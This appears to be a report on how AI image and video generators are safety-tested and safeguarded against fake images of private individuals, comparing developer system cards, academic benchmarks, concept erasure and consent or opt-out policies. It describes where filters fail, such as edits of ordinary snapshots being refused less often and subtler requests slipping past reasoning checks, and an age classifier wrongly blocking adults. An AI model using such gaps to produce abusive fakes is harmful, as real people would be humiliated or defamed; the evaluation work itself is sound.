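A fake of a private individual could fall into at least four of these rows. A fake nude belongs under "Sexual", where the safeguards did best among the rows in which anything got through. That row combines sexual pictures of real and invented people, which OpenAI had separated for Sora 2. "Abuse" seems to cover bullying and harassment, but the card does not define it. An impersonation meant to defraud someone might count as wrongdoing, the row where the safeguards did worst.

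The only mention of real people in the results is in a footnote that lists what the "Other" row covers: religious figures, religious satire, "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", attempts to trick the system into dropping its rules, and requests based on images. OpenAI thus grouped deepfakes of real people, which it warns of as a new risk at the start of the card, with four unrelated categories.

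OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts in each row, but the percentages can be used to estimate it. The overall results are consistent with 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April. The results for "Abuse" are consistent with 118 prompts, two of which led to an unsafe image, and those for "Other" with about 914, of which 15 did. By these estimates, "Other" was the largest row, with nearly three in ten of all prompts. If 50 of its prompts asked for compromising pictures of real people, the failure rate on those 50 could be anywhere from zero to 30 per cent, depending on how many of the 15 failures were among them.

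Small counts also make it hard to tell whether protection is improving. The share of "Sexual" prompts that led to an unsafe image fell from 2.07 per cent with Images 2.0 to 0.52 per cent with Sunburst. These percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean a fall from four unsafe images to one. OpenAI tested each such change and found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown.

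Comparisons between cards are even less reliable. In April, OpenAI reported that 27 of 3,112 images, or 0.87 per cent, got past the safeguards of Images 2.0. In September it used the same product as a baseline and reported 1.64 per cent, nearly twice the April rate. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though the grader, the safeguards or some of the prompts may have changed. Sunburst's September figure, 1.09 per cent, makes it look less safe than Images 2.0 when compared with the April figure, but slightly safer when compared with the September one.

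Images 2.5 has a new safeguard directly relevant to private people. It analyses an uploaded image and the user's prompt together to look for malicious edits, so it might detect when an innocent photo and an innocent-sounding request combine to produce something cruel. The card has no separate result for this safeguard. A footnote shows that the test includes requests involving an image, but these are also categorised as "Other".

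OpenAI replaced this version within weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the launch post of 4 November, announced faster generation, more precise editing and the ability to turn still images into short animated GIFs. The new version has its own system card, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index describes as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. With animation, a user could turn a classmate's photo into a short loop that mocks how they move as well as how they look.

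According to the launch post, people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one in a million were an abusive fake of a real person, that would make 4,000 a week. Outsiders cannot tell whether the true rate is higher or lower, because the cards for Sora 2, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 do not report how often real requests are abusive. OpenAI could have estimated this rate for Images 2.5, because it says it studied how harms arise in actual use.

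### Harms that get a test of their own

In the same documents, OpenAI reported on one harm in more depth. For Images 2.0, it wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as diagrams, that might help a beginner make a biological toxin, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote a special policy, built a test set of 772 images for this risk, and used it to check the filter. It gave no figures for the result, saying only that it was comparable to its filters for text. Even so, OpenAI disclosed what it tested, how large the test was and who checked the pictures, which is more than the card includes about harm to any real person.

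This attention follows from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests of biological and hacking knowledge so that the model had to write its answers inside a picture. Fake images of private people are outside these categories, regardless of how many are made.

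Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the other harm with a dedicated evaluation, which does protect many private people. In November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM in images. The card has sections on tests before and after deployment, trials with partners, known limitations, and how performance varies between demographic groups. The classifier judges what a picture shows, so it works whether or not the child is well known. The card also shows that a developer can break results down by who is pictured if it chooses to. But the classifier detects only CSAM, so it does not protect adults, or a pupil whose classmates have made images that ridicule but do not sexualize them.

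### Other developers

Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* lists the common risk areas of image generators as violence and gore, sexual content or nudity, "depictions of public figures", and the copying of trademarks and other protected material. A fake nude of a private person would count as sexual content, but a fake picture of the same person shoplifting would not fit any of these categories. Microsoft does treat this kind of harm as misuse, since its rules for users forbid deceiving people about, or impersonating, any real individual.

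Google's model cards for its Gemini image models list the policies the models should follow but give no safety figures for each category, so readers cannot draw even the rough conclusions that OpenAI's September table allows. xAI's 2025 cards for Grok 4 covered the chatbot's text answers and gave outsiders no warning of what its image tools would do on X a few months later. Midjourney, one of the most widely used image generators, had published no system card by the end of 2025.

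Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the open FLUX models, reported in its 2025 model card for the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext that outside evaluators had tried to make the model produce CSAM and NCII, both from text and from uploaded images. Testing with uploaded images matters most for private people. The company described the results in words but published no failure rates, so outsiders don't know how well the model did.

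### Untested or unreported?

When a card gives no figure for a harm, the developer may not have tested for it, or may have tested for it without publishing the result. The documents contain several clear examples of unpublished results. OpenAI had red teamers test Sora 2 against its policy on likeness and used their findings to adjust its filters and blocklists, but among the published scores, likeness is mentioned only in the one for sexual content. For both Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI reports running several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors" but gives no results. Those evaluations may well cover the fake nudes of pupils that schools have had to deal with.

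The claim that OpenAI does not test for harm to private people is therefore unproven, and for sexual images it is probably wrong. The evidence of testing is weaker for non-sexual fakes. It consists only of the footnote to "Other", the undefined "Abuse" row and the red teaming of Sora 2's likeness policy, none of which shows whether any prompt concerned a private person such as a teacher or colleague.

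OpenAI published its results for wrongdoing, where its safeguards did worst, and for sexual videos with a person's likeness. A percentage for pictures of private people would reveal no more about how to defeat the filters than those figures do. A developer might have good reason not to publish more, because a table showing that filters fail more often on one kind of victim could guide people who want to harm that kind of victim, but OpenAI has not applied this reasoning consistently.

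When a system card doesn't report results for private people, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer tested thoroughly and found good results, found bad results, or never tested. The developer has the prompts and could sort them by who was in the picture, and OpenAI did something close to that for one harm when it evaluated Sora 2. Otherwise, anyone who wants to know how a generator treats an unknown person's photo has to test it themselves.

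## What do public benchmarks for image and video models test?

Academic researchers publish benchmarks, which are test suites that others can run on any image or video model. Outsiders can usually read a benchmark's categories and count its items, so they can see what it leaves out. System cards rarely allow this. The benchmarks described here all include sexual content, and most include bullying or harassment in some form. Very few test for what happened in the school cases, where someone used a photo of a particular private person to harm her. The tests that come closest date from 2026 and use computer-generated people.

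### Prompts without photos

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest benchmarks for text-to-image models, with 44 categories across fairness, toxicity and privacy. The researchers gathered prompts that people had typed into image generators and used three language models to sort them, keeping a label only when all three gave the same one. The test uses 2,433 of these prompts and another 236 that the researchers wrote for fairness. To score the pictures, they trained a classifier, ImageGuard, on tens of thousands of images that people had labelled. A model's safety rate is the share of its pictures that ImageGuard classifies as safe.

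The privacy domain has no category for private individuals. Its prompts cover three subjects: 297 concern public figures (politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and intellectuals), 299 concern copyrights and trademarks, and 50 concern identity documents. A private person could appear only in the identity document prompts, as the holder of a forged card.

The 12 diffusion models did poorly on public figures. SDXL had the highest safety rate, 62 per cent. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had 19 per cent, so about four in five of its pictures in that category counted as unsafe.

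Another 299 prompts concern humiliation, which covers bullying, public shaming and embarrassment. This is closer to what happens to pupils and colleagues, but a model that receives only text invents the person it draws. If it draws classmates mocking a boy, the image depicts bullying without harming any particular boy. The test therefore measures whether a model will draw cruel scenes, but it can't measure whether a user could use the model to harm someone they know.

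ImageGuard also did worst on humiliation among the nine toxicity and privacy tasks. Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.47 on humiliation, compared with 0.88 on public figures. F1 combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe images it catches, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Annotators also had to assign each unsafe image only to its predominant category, so a sexual picture meant to shame someone would probably count only as sexual. The researchers acknowledge that their benchmark does not explore deepfakes enough and say they intend to fill the gap.

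Video benchmarks began in much the same way. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built *T2VSafetyBench* for text-to-video models, using thousands of prompts from real users, a language model and known attacks on filters. Its original version has twelve categories, including pornography, violence, misinformation and public figures. They used GPT-4 to judge whether frames from each video were unsafe, and the results generally agreed with human reviewers' judgments. No model was the safest in every category.

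One of the twelve categories, temporal risk, covers videos that are harmful only because of the sequence of their frames. That could matter for private people, because a clip that mocks how a colleague walks may contain no single frame that looks cruel. But the prompts are text, so the colleague would again be invented. *ConceptGuard* (2025) adapted the benchmark to models that take a picture along with the text, the kind someone would use to animate a colleague's photo. However, the original benchmark's only category for real people is public figures.

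### Tests that start from a picture

A benchmark needs input images to test what a generator does with somebody's photo. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a test of "unified" models, which can both read and produce text and images. Of its 6,802 items, 3,124 ask for an image. The researchers made these by turning each of 781 descriptions of unsafe images into four kinds of request: a text prompt, an edit to one picture, a combination of two pictures, and a series of edits. Because all four aim at the same result, the researchers can compare how well a model's safeguards work for each kind of request.

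AI did most of the work of building and scoring this benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the descriptions and requests, a related Google model generated the input pictures, and human experts removed items that did not fit. Three AI models then judged each result. On a subset that people also rated, the AI and human scores correlated closely (0.96).

The difference between text prompts and edits matters for private people because they are exposed mainly through photos. Gemini 2.5 produced unsafe images for 44 per cent of text prompts and 52 per cent of single edits. GPT-5 did so for 26 and 29 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some open models showed the opposite pattern. Alibaba's Qwen-Image produced unsafe images for 73 per cent of text prompts and 57 per cent of edits, possibly because a model that edits badly also fails to carry out harmful edits. All these models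 date from 2025 or earlier.

Private individuals could appear in several of the 15 subcategories for images:

- Harassment covers abuse, humiliation and name-calling aimed at individuals. A picture that ridicules a classmate would belong here.
- The right of publicity covers the use of someone's name or likeness, without their consent, to sell or endorse goods. This protects unknown people too, but only from appearing in advertisements.
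- Event manipulation covers invented political events, arrests, and public figures in fabricated situations. A fake of a teacher drinking in his classroom is the same kind of deception, but the definition does not clearly include it.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) has no subcategory of its own, so a fake nude of a colleague would fall under explicit nudity, together with nudes of people who do not exist. The definition of explicit nudity rules out erotic images even of consenting adults, so consent does not affect the classification.

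The people in the input pictures are synthetic, but a filter that checked faces against a list of celebrities would not match them, just as it would not match a pupil. Lee and colleagues therefore test how models treat unknown faces. Their headline figures average over every kind of harm, from gore to forged passports, so readers cannot tell from them whether a model protects a stranger in a photo from ridicule.

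Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested editing systems with a benchmark called EditSafetyBench. It contains 660 images from an existing collection, UnsafeBench, divided evenly among 11 categories of risk, with as many safe images as unsafe ones in each. One category is harassment, defined as mocking, threatening or bullying an individual. The researchers paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three are neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three aim to reduce harm, such as blurring private details; and three openly ask for something unsafe. Of the 5,940 resulting pairs, 540 concern harassment. The researchers recorded whether each system returned an image but did not judge what the image showed.

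They found that the commercial systems' refusals depended far more on the instruction than on the image. Google's system refused 87 per cent of the openly unsafe instructions and OpenAI's refused 82 per cent. When the image was unsafe and the instruction neutral, they refused only 24 and 22 per cent respectively. The image mattered more in the sexual category, where OpenAI's system carried out 60 per cent of the edits to safe images and 15 per cent of the edits to unsafe ones.

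These instructions can hardly express harassment of one person, because each has to make sense for all 660 images and so can't refer to anything particular about the person in one of them. A request to brighten a photo fits any image, but a request to make a man look drunk in front of his pupils fits only a photo of a teacher. In EditSafetyBench, the harassment therefore has to be in the image already, and the test measures whether a system will retouch or amplify it. But a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate usually starts from an ordinary photo and makes it cruel by editing it. Yang and colleagues had a good reason to use identical instructions, which ensure that any difference in how a system handles safe and unsafe images comes from the images themselves.

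Their choice of images narrows the test further. They scored the candidates with OpenAI's moderation tool, then kept the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest. This makes the labels clear, but it also favours harassment that a classifier can detect and tends to drop pictures that are cruel only because of who is in them.

The test closest to an attack on a private individual applies an openly unsafe instruction to a harmless photo. To check their results, Yang and colleagues also ran the nine instructions on 200 everyday photos from another collection. OpenAI's system, a cheaper and older model, refused 69 per cent of the openly unsafe instructions on these photos, compared with 82 per cent on the safe images in the main test. Google's refused 89 per cent on the everyday photos and 87 per cent on the safe images. OpenAI's system, at least, seems to refuse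 less often when the image is an ordinary snapshot than when it has a risky theme. The researchers accept that neither collection reflects the full variety of what people upload.

### Harm that the picture does not show

A stranger who looks at the fake of the teacher with his glass of wine sees nothing wrong. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem they call functional visual harm, which comes from what a picture enables and not just what it depicts. For example, a forged laboratory certificate contains only text and tables, but someone could use it to pass off unsafe water as drinkable.

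One benchmark consists of 669 text prompts. AI agents drafted 750, and the researchers kept those that passed an automatic review and that at least four of five human reviewers then accepted. They sorted the prompts by ten domains of risk and by what the image would do: help someone carry out a harmful act, fabricate evidence, imitate a screen or conversation, borrow the authority of an institution, or make a harmful message persuasive.

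The 11 generators tested refused an average of 2.45 per cent of the requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.4 per cent. Three AI judges rated how fully each finished image achieved the harmful aim, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. The reviewers had accepted only prompts with a clear harmful objective, so ambiguity does not explain the low refusal rate. The harmful aim is often much less clear in requests that target private people.

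Zhu and colleagues also tested existing safety classifiers on 500 of the harmful images. Given only the image, five classifiers caught between 1.6 and 44 per cent. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught 15 per cent from the image alone and 43 per cent when also given the prompt. OpenAI reported a similar pattern for ChatGPT Images 2.0.

The researchers' own method did much better. For each of the five functions, it checks whether the relevant content is present, whether it is harmful and whether the presentation supports the harm, then looks for an innocent explanation. It detected 80 or 91 per cent of the harmful images, depending on the underlying model, and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. But it relies on visible evidence, such as contradictory figures in a record, and a convincing fake of a teacher drinking in class contains no such contradiction.

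The prompts could include a private individual as the victim of fabricated evidence or an invented conversation, but the benchmark was not built to measure harm to private people. It supplies no reference photos, and it groups targeted harassment with hate and extremism, and sexual exploitation with other sexual content. None of the paper's ten examples of harmful images targets a particular person. They include a phishing email, a poster for a false cancer treatment and an investment scam.

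### Synthetic strangers

Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) designed *BODYBENCH*, a benchmark based on fake nudes of ordinary people. It tests whether people can block AI edits of their photos by adding noise, too faint to see, before posting them. It does not test whether generators refuse to make such images. Earlier tests of this protection used celebrity face collections such as VGGFace and CelebA, small sets of pictures from the web, or benchmarks of a few dozen images. Those benchmarks asked for harmless changes, such as a new background, so they gave no evidence about the abuse people most fear.

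The researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four everyday settings. They avoided real photos because, in their view, using someone's picture in such a test could harm that person even with consent.

They scored each result on whether it was sexual, whether it looked natural, and whether the person was still recognisable. To test recognisability, they used face-recognition software to compare the face in the result with the one in the original picture. This method needs no list of famous people, so it works as well for a pupil or an invented stranger as for a film star.

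Only one of the four protection methods worked, and only if the person protecting the photo knew in advance exactly which part the abuser would alter, which nobody can know in practice. Standard measures of success, which compare images pixel by pixel, had almost no correlation with whether the result contained nudity, so a protection could have looked effective in earlier tests while failing to prevent the abuse. The benchmark is limited to adults wearing a long-sleeved shirt and jeans.

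*VETO* (2026), another study of how to protect images from AI editing, includes defamation as a domain. The researchers generated realistic but fictitious people for this domain. Two researchers reviewed every pair of image and instruction, and pairs were discarded if the face was not recognisable enough for an edit that depended on identity. The defamation domain is closer to the teacher's case than a general misinformation category is, because the harm is to one person's reputation.

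Using fictitious people allows such tests without creating new victims. But these people have no colleagues, parents or classmates, and a scene can be false about them only if the benchmark's designers write down what really happened.

### Removing a person from a model

Other researchers try to protect people by changing the model itself. Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it can no longer produce a chosen thing, such as nudity, a painter's style or a particular person's face. In principle, someone could ask a developer to remove their face from a model this way.

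Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential method for removing a concept from an image model in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They compare two of the original model's predictions of the noise in a picture, *p* with no prompt and *c* with the concept in the prompt. The difference, *c* − *p*, is the direction in which the concept changes the picture. They then train a copy of the model to go the opposite way, so that it learns to predict *p* − *s*(*c* − *p*) whenever the concept appears in the prompt, where *s* is the strength of the erasure.

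In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended erasure to as many as 100 celebrities at once in Stable Diffusion. To check the results automatically, they generated pictures from each erased name and counted how often a celebrity recogniser released by GIPHY identified the person. A good method brings that figure close to zero for erased names and keeps it high for other celebrities whom the model should still be able to draw.

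This procedure excludes private individuals at two points. The recogniser can identify only about 2,300 famous faces. It would never identify a warehouse worker, so erasure would appear perfect even if nobody had changed the model. Lu and colleagues also chose celebrities whom the recogniser identified correctly in more than 99 per cent of the original model's images. Everyone in the test therefore had to be famous enough for the model to draw and the recogniser to identify. *Six-CD* (2024), a benchmark for comparing erasure methods, likewise has a category for celebrity identities.

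Newer tests of erasure do not always include people. Li and colleagues ran four methods, including MACE, on their toxicity prompts. MACE did best, raising the safety rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 53 to 80 per cent overall and from 53 to 83 per cent on humiliation. This suggests that erasure can make a model draw fewer cruel scenes. It does not show whether erasure can remove a person, because they did not run the methods on their 297 prompts about public figures.

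Some researchers have tested identities that are not famous. In *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a single picture of a person to alter a face generator so that it could no longer reproduce that face. They measured success by comparing faces, as Qiwei and colleagues later did, and took some of their test faces from a collection of ordinary portraits on Flickr. Their generator makes only faces and takes no text prompts, so the result does not directly apply to the products people use to edit photos.

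The focus on celebrities is partly justified for text-to-image models, because a model that cannot draw a school pupil from her name has no likeness of her to erase. Removing a name from a model does not remove its general ability to copy a face from an uploaded photo.

*Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of image-editing methods, recommends that editing systems protect both public figures and private individuals, including by suppressing specific identities on request. It also proposes MACE and similar erasure methods as a possible layer of safety, but neither the celebrity tests nor the toxicity tests show that erasure could keep an unknown person's uploaded photo out of an edit.

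### Six benchmarks compared

The table compares six of the benchmarks. The first five test generators or editing systems, and the last tests protections for photos.

| Benchmark | Category for public figures? | Category for NCII? | Photos of unknown people? | Relationship or consent stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, T2ISafety | Yes, 297 prompts | No | No, text only | No |
| Miao and colleagues, T2VSafetyBench | Yes | No | No, text only | No |
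| Lee and colleagues, UniSAFE | No, but one definition mentions them | No | Some, all AI-generated | Consent in some definitions; relationship no |
| Yang and colleagues, EditSafetyBench | No, but "political" includes politicians | No | Not recorded | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, FVH-Bench | No | No | No, text only | Not in its categories |
| Qiwei and colleagues, BODYBENCH | No | Yes, the whole benchmark | Yes, all AI-generated | Assumes no consent; relationship no |

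Two of the six benchmarks have a category for public figures, and two more mention public figures or politicians within a broader category. Only BODYBENCH has a category for NCII. For Sora 2, OpenAI separated sexual images of identifiable people from other sexual images, but none of the five benchmarks that test generators or editing systems does this. Two benchmarks deliberately use pictures of unknown people, all of them synthetic, and consent plays some part in both. No benchmark has a category based on how the user knows the person in the picture.

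The counts apply only to these six benchmarks, which are a small selection. *VETO*, for example, has a defamation domain with no direct equivalent in any of the six.

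## How do safeguards decide whose image to protect?

Most of the benchmarks above have no category for private individuals. This matters more because some safeguards don't protect everyone equally. A content filter checks what an image shows, regardless of who is in it, so it can protect a pupil as readily as a film star. An identity filter depends on who is in the image, usually checking a name or face against a list, and it protects only the people on that list. Some products have also asked for consent, either from the person depicted or from the user who uploads the photo.

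### Names and famous faces

OpenAI built its early safeguards around names because DALL·E 3 took only text. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several layers meant to keep public figures out of the pictures. ChatGPT, which passed users' requests to the generator, could refuse them, and a blocklist caught particular names. ChatGPT also removed names from prompts. In one test, it replaced Kim Jong-un's name with "a political leader". Finally, a classifier checked the finished pictures for famous faces. OpenAI needed this step because an early version sometimes drew real celebrities in response to vague requests such as "a famous pop-star".

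These layers worked well at blocking images of public figures. On 500 artificial prompts asking for public figures, 2.5 per cent of the early version's images showed one, and none of the launch version's did. OpenAI also tried 500 prompts from real users that had tended to produce famous faces. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent of them, the image system blocked another 29 per cent, and about 0.7 per cent still led to a picture of a public figure. OpenAI identified the people in the pictures by using software to detect faces, GPT-4 to name them, and people to review the names, so an unknown person's face would have gone unnamed.

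The lack of protection for private people mattered little when generators took only text, but it matters once users can upload photos. A request to change a photo of a colleague need not contain his name, so a blocklist has nothing to match. A face classifier also fails, because it compares each face with stored examples and his isn't among them. A developer could collect the faces of everyone who wanted protection, but the resulting database would itself be a privacy risk.

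When OpenAI launched its 2025 image generator, it mostly stopped blocking images of public figures. It let users depict famous adults under the safeguards it already used for uploaded photos of people, but still sought to block photorealistic images of famous minors. Since then, ChatGPT's image tools have given public figures and private people roughly the same protection, except that public figures have one extra option.

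### Opt-out lists

OpenAI let public figures join a list if they did not want its generator to depict them. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wanted the policy to apply equally to everyone, whatever their status, and did not want OpenAI to judge who was "important enough" to deserve protection. The list would let anyone the models could depict decide for themselves.

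OpenAI's opt-out list is a fair way to decide which famous people to block, but it does little for people who are not famous. A nurse whose face the model has never learned has no reason to join, yet the system can depict her if somebody uploads her photo. OpenAI does not explain whether the list applies to uploaded photos. If it does, she would have to give OpenAI a picture of her face before anyone targeted her. One reader asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures under Jang's post.

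Meta briefly gave ordinary people a strong reason to opt out when it launched an image model, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture. Tagging an account worked like naming a celebrity in a text prompt, so a shop assistant with a public account became as easy to depict as an actor. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders had to opt out and that Meta did not notify them when someone used their likeness. Bradbury (2026) explained in *Turn off this Meta setting before someone generates AI images of you* that opting out stopped only future images and left earlier ones in circulation.

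The Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out of Meta's AI image feature. The talent agency CAA called for Meta to obtain consent first. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. An opt-out suits actors whose union and agents watch for such launches. Most private people would have had to read about the feature in the news during the three days before Meta withdrew it to know they could opt out.

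### Filters for nudity

A nudity filter does not need a list of people to protect, but it depends heavily on its training pictures, as OpenAI's account of the filter it built for DALL·E 3 shows. The developers first labelled pictures by their prompts, assuming that an unsafe prompt would produce an unsafe picture. That was often wrong, so they used a Microsoft image-analysis tool to correct the labels. The filter still missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual. To fix that, the developers took many harmless pictures and covered a fifth of each with a piece of a sexual image. They also pasted harmless pictures into others so that the filter would not just learn to detect pasting.

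The original filter caught one of 64 particularly hard sexual images, and the final version caught 50. On images from early users, the share caught rose from 73.5 to 93.9 per cent. On a third test set, false alarms fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent, while the share of sexual images caught barely changed. OpenAI could make these improvements without knowing who was in the pictures.

OpenAI tested its 2025 generator on erotic requests as a separate category. On 364 conversations from human testers, 97.1 per cent of results were free of unsafe output with the filters alone, and 97.9 per cent when the chat model could also refuse. On 927 conversations written by a model, the figures were 99.0 and 99.2 per cent. OpenAI wrote that it had stronger safeguards against non-consensual intimate imagery and sexual deepfakes, but it did not score these categories separately.

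Smaller companies that build on OpenAI's technology can also use its free moderation model, which scores text and images for harmful content. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model checks both text and images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks only text for harassment. A company that relied on this tool alone would be checking for nude pictures of a classmate but not for pictures that ridicule her. Even in text, the model detects sexual content better than harassment. It scored 0.95 for sexual content, 0.83 for harassment and 0.64 for harassment that includes threats, where 1 is perfect.

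### Detecting children in photos

When OpenAI launched its 2025 generator, it did not let users edit uploaded photos of realistic-looking children. To enforce this, it built a classifier that labels each upload as "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult", or "photorealistic child". If a photo shows both an adult and a child, the label should be "photorealistic child". OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people.

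| | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

Precision is the share of images given a label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of images that should have received a label and did. The classifier's recall was 97 per cent for the 1,113 children, so it failed to label about 33 of them correctly. Its recall was 77.6 per cent for the 919 adults, so it failed to label about 206 of them correctly. It failed to detect only about 20 of the 2,033 people, so it must have labelled at least about 185 of those adults as children.

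OpenAI deliberately tuned its age classifier to label doubtful cases as children, because it considered mistaking a child for an adult much worse than the reverse. The first error may let the system edit a child's photo under the looser rules for adults, while the second denies a user an edit that those rules would allow.

The system wrongly blocks some photos of adults, particularly those who look young. In the test, the classifier mistook about one adult in five for a child. Photos of adults probably outnumber photos of children in everyday use, so wrong refusals would make up a larger share of all refusals than in the test. If users uploaded 1,000 photos of people, 100 of them children, and the test's error rates held, the system would block 97 of the children's photos and about 180 of the adults'. Nearly two-thirds of the blocked photos would then show adults. A 22-year-old who only wanted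 a brighter background for her graduation picture might be refused. A few of the blocked edits would be abusive, so young-looking women would gain some protection by accident.

This is one of the most useful safeguards OpenAI has described for private minors, because it works even if nobody outside a child's school has heard of her. The ban covered every edit, so it stops mocking edits as well as sexual ones. It is probably weakest for older teenagers, since a 17-year-old is surely harder to tell from an adult than a six-year-old is. OpenAI did not report results by age, and if most of the test images showed young children, the miss rate for the teenagers in the school cases could be well above 3 per cent. OpenAI also introduced the ban as a launch policy, which it planned to review.

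### Consent from the person depicted

For its video app, Sora, OpenAI went further and blocked videos of all real people except those who had agreed to appear. Users could enrol their own appearance and voice through a feature called cameo, which OpenAI later renamed "characters". According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), enrolled users chose who could use their likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. Extra classifiers screened videos of real people for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

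This default suited private individuals better than any list. A teacher who had never heard of Sora was covered without doing anything, because the app rejected uploads that showed any realistic person. The software only had to detect that a photo contained a person, which is much easier than identifying them. In testing, the 2025 image classifier missed only 1 per cent of photorealistic people.

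The rule also stopped people from animating a friend's birthday photo, and OpenAI relaxed it in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could then upload photos of other people after stating that everyone shown had consented. OpenAI presented the change as a way to make videos of family and friends. It applied stricter limits to videos made from these photos than to those made with characters, and even stricter limits if the photo showed children or people who looked young.

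A user's statement is weak protection, because someone willing to humiliate a colleague will probably also be willing to lie. It may make some users hesitate, and it gives OpenAI clearer grounds to punish those who lie. But consent to one video doesn't cover others. A new employee might let his workmates animate a photo of him dancing but never agree to the clip in which he wets himself. Enrolled users could check the drafts or turn on a setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance, but OpenAI described no way for someone in an uploaded photo to see the result or choose that setting. The stricter limits on uploads may have covered some embarrassing scenes, but OpenAI did not list those limits.

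OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026, about a month after it began to accept photos of people, so none of these features is still available there. The rule that protected every unenrolled person by default had lasted just under six months. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their products. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, the company dropped both the model and the app as part of wider cuts to projects that used a lot of server capacity, but it has a plan to bring Sora back.

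OpenAI has not applied the idea to still images, as far as its documents show. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers and monitoring but no step at which anyone gives or states consent.

### Models that weigh the request and the picture together

The main safeguard in that system is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies. It checks the generator's text and image inputs, then the finished picture. A simple nudity filter would pass both a photo of a teacher and an edit that puts a glass of wine in his hand. A reasoning model could detect that the edit would suggest misconduct, because the room is a classroom and the user wants the result to look like a phone snapshot.

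This approach could help private people more than the others, because it depends on neither fame nor nudity. But the model can use only the information the user supplies. If a user writes that he wants to get the teacher sacked, his intent is clear. If he gives no reason, a request from a parent with a grudge may be identical to one from the teacher himself, who might want the edit for a retirement party.

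OpenAI's results suggest that these checks do worse on less obvious cases. In the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the checks on prompts caught 47.8 per cent of rule-breaking images, compared with 77.2 per cent in the ordinary mode. The thinking mode had probably already turned the more blatant requests into harmless pictures, leaving the less obvious ones. A request for a cruel edit that reads like an ordinary one would probably also be hard to catch.

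### Do content filters already protect everyone?

There is a good case that developers do not need to test for private individuals at all. A filter that blocks every sexual edit of a photo protects a pupil just as it protects an actress, because it does not need her name or a copy of her face. Sexual images are also the most serious harm that private people have suffered, both in the school cases and in the Grok episode, when users made sexualised images from ordinary photos posted online. On this view, tests on public figures exist because famous people pose an additional problem, political deception, and they are only part of the protection. The published figures offer some support, since Sora 2's filters did slightly better on sexual videos with a real person's likeness than on those without. Legislators have taken a similar approach. According to the Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures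 Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, the EU has agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate NCII, a description that does not depend on the victim's fame.

The argument is largely right for nudity, the clearest case. A filter that ignores identity may still work less well on some kinds of picture, so a developer could test it on blurry phone photos of unknown people. That test would check the filter's quality, and its absence would not show that the developer had designed protection only for famous people.

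Swimsuit edits are harder to judge because the person pictured may want them. A woman might want to see herself in a bikini before buying it, and a shop might want to show its stock on a model who has agreed. But strangers have also made such edits to photos of thousands of women on X. A content filter could block all edits that put a real person into revealing clothes. This would fully protect private people from these edits, but shoppers and shops would lose a useful tool. Private people's protection therefore depends on which edits the developer chooses to block, and a test suite that counts only nudity will not show whether swimsuit edits are among them.

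A filter cannot identify a fabricated confession from the video alone. A video might show a man at a kitchen table admitting that he stole from a charity. It is drama if he is an amateur actor who wrote the script, but if he is the charity's treasurer and a rival made the clip, he could lose his position and his friends. A filter that blocked every confession it found in a transcript would also block a great deal of fiction, and it would still miss false scenes with no words. Meta said that Muse Image had protections against "defamatory imagery of real people" as well as violent and sexual imagery. A system can recognise violence in a picture, but whether a picture is defamatory depends on whether the scene is false, and for a private person there is usually no public record to check.

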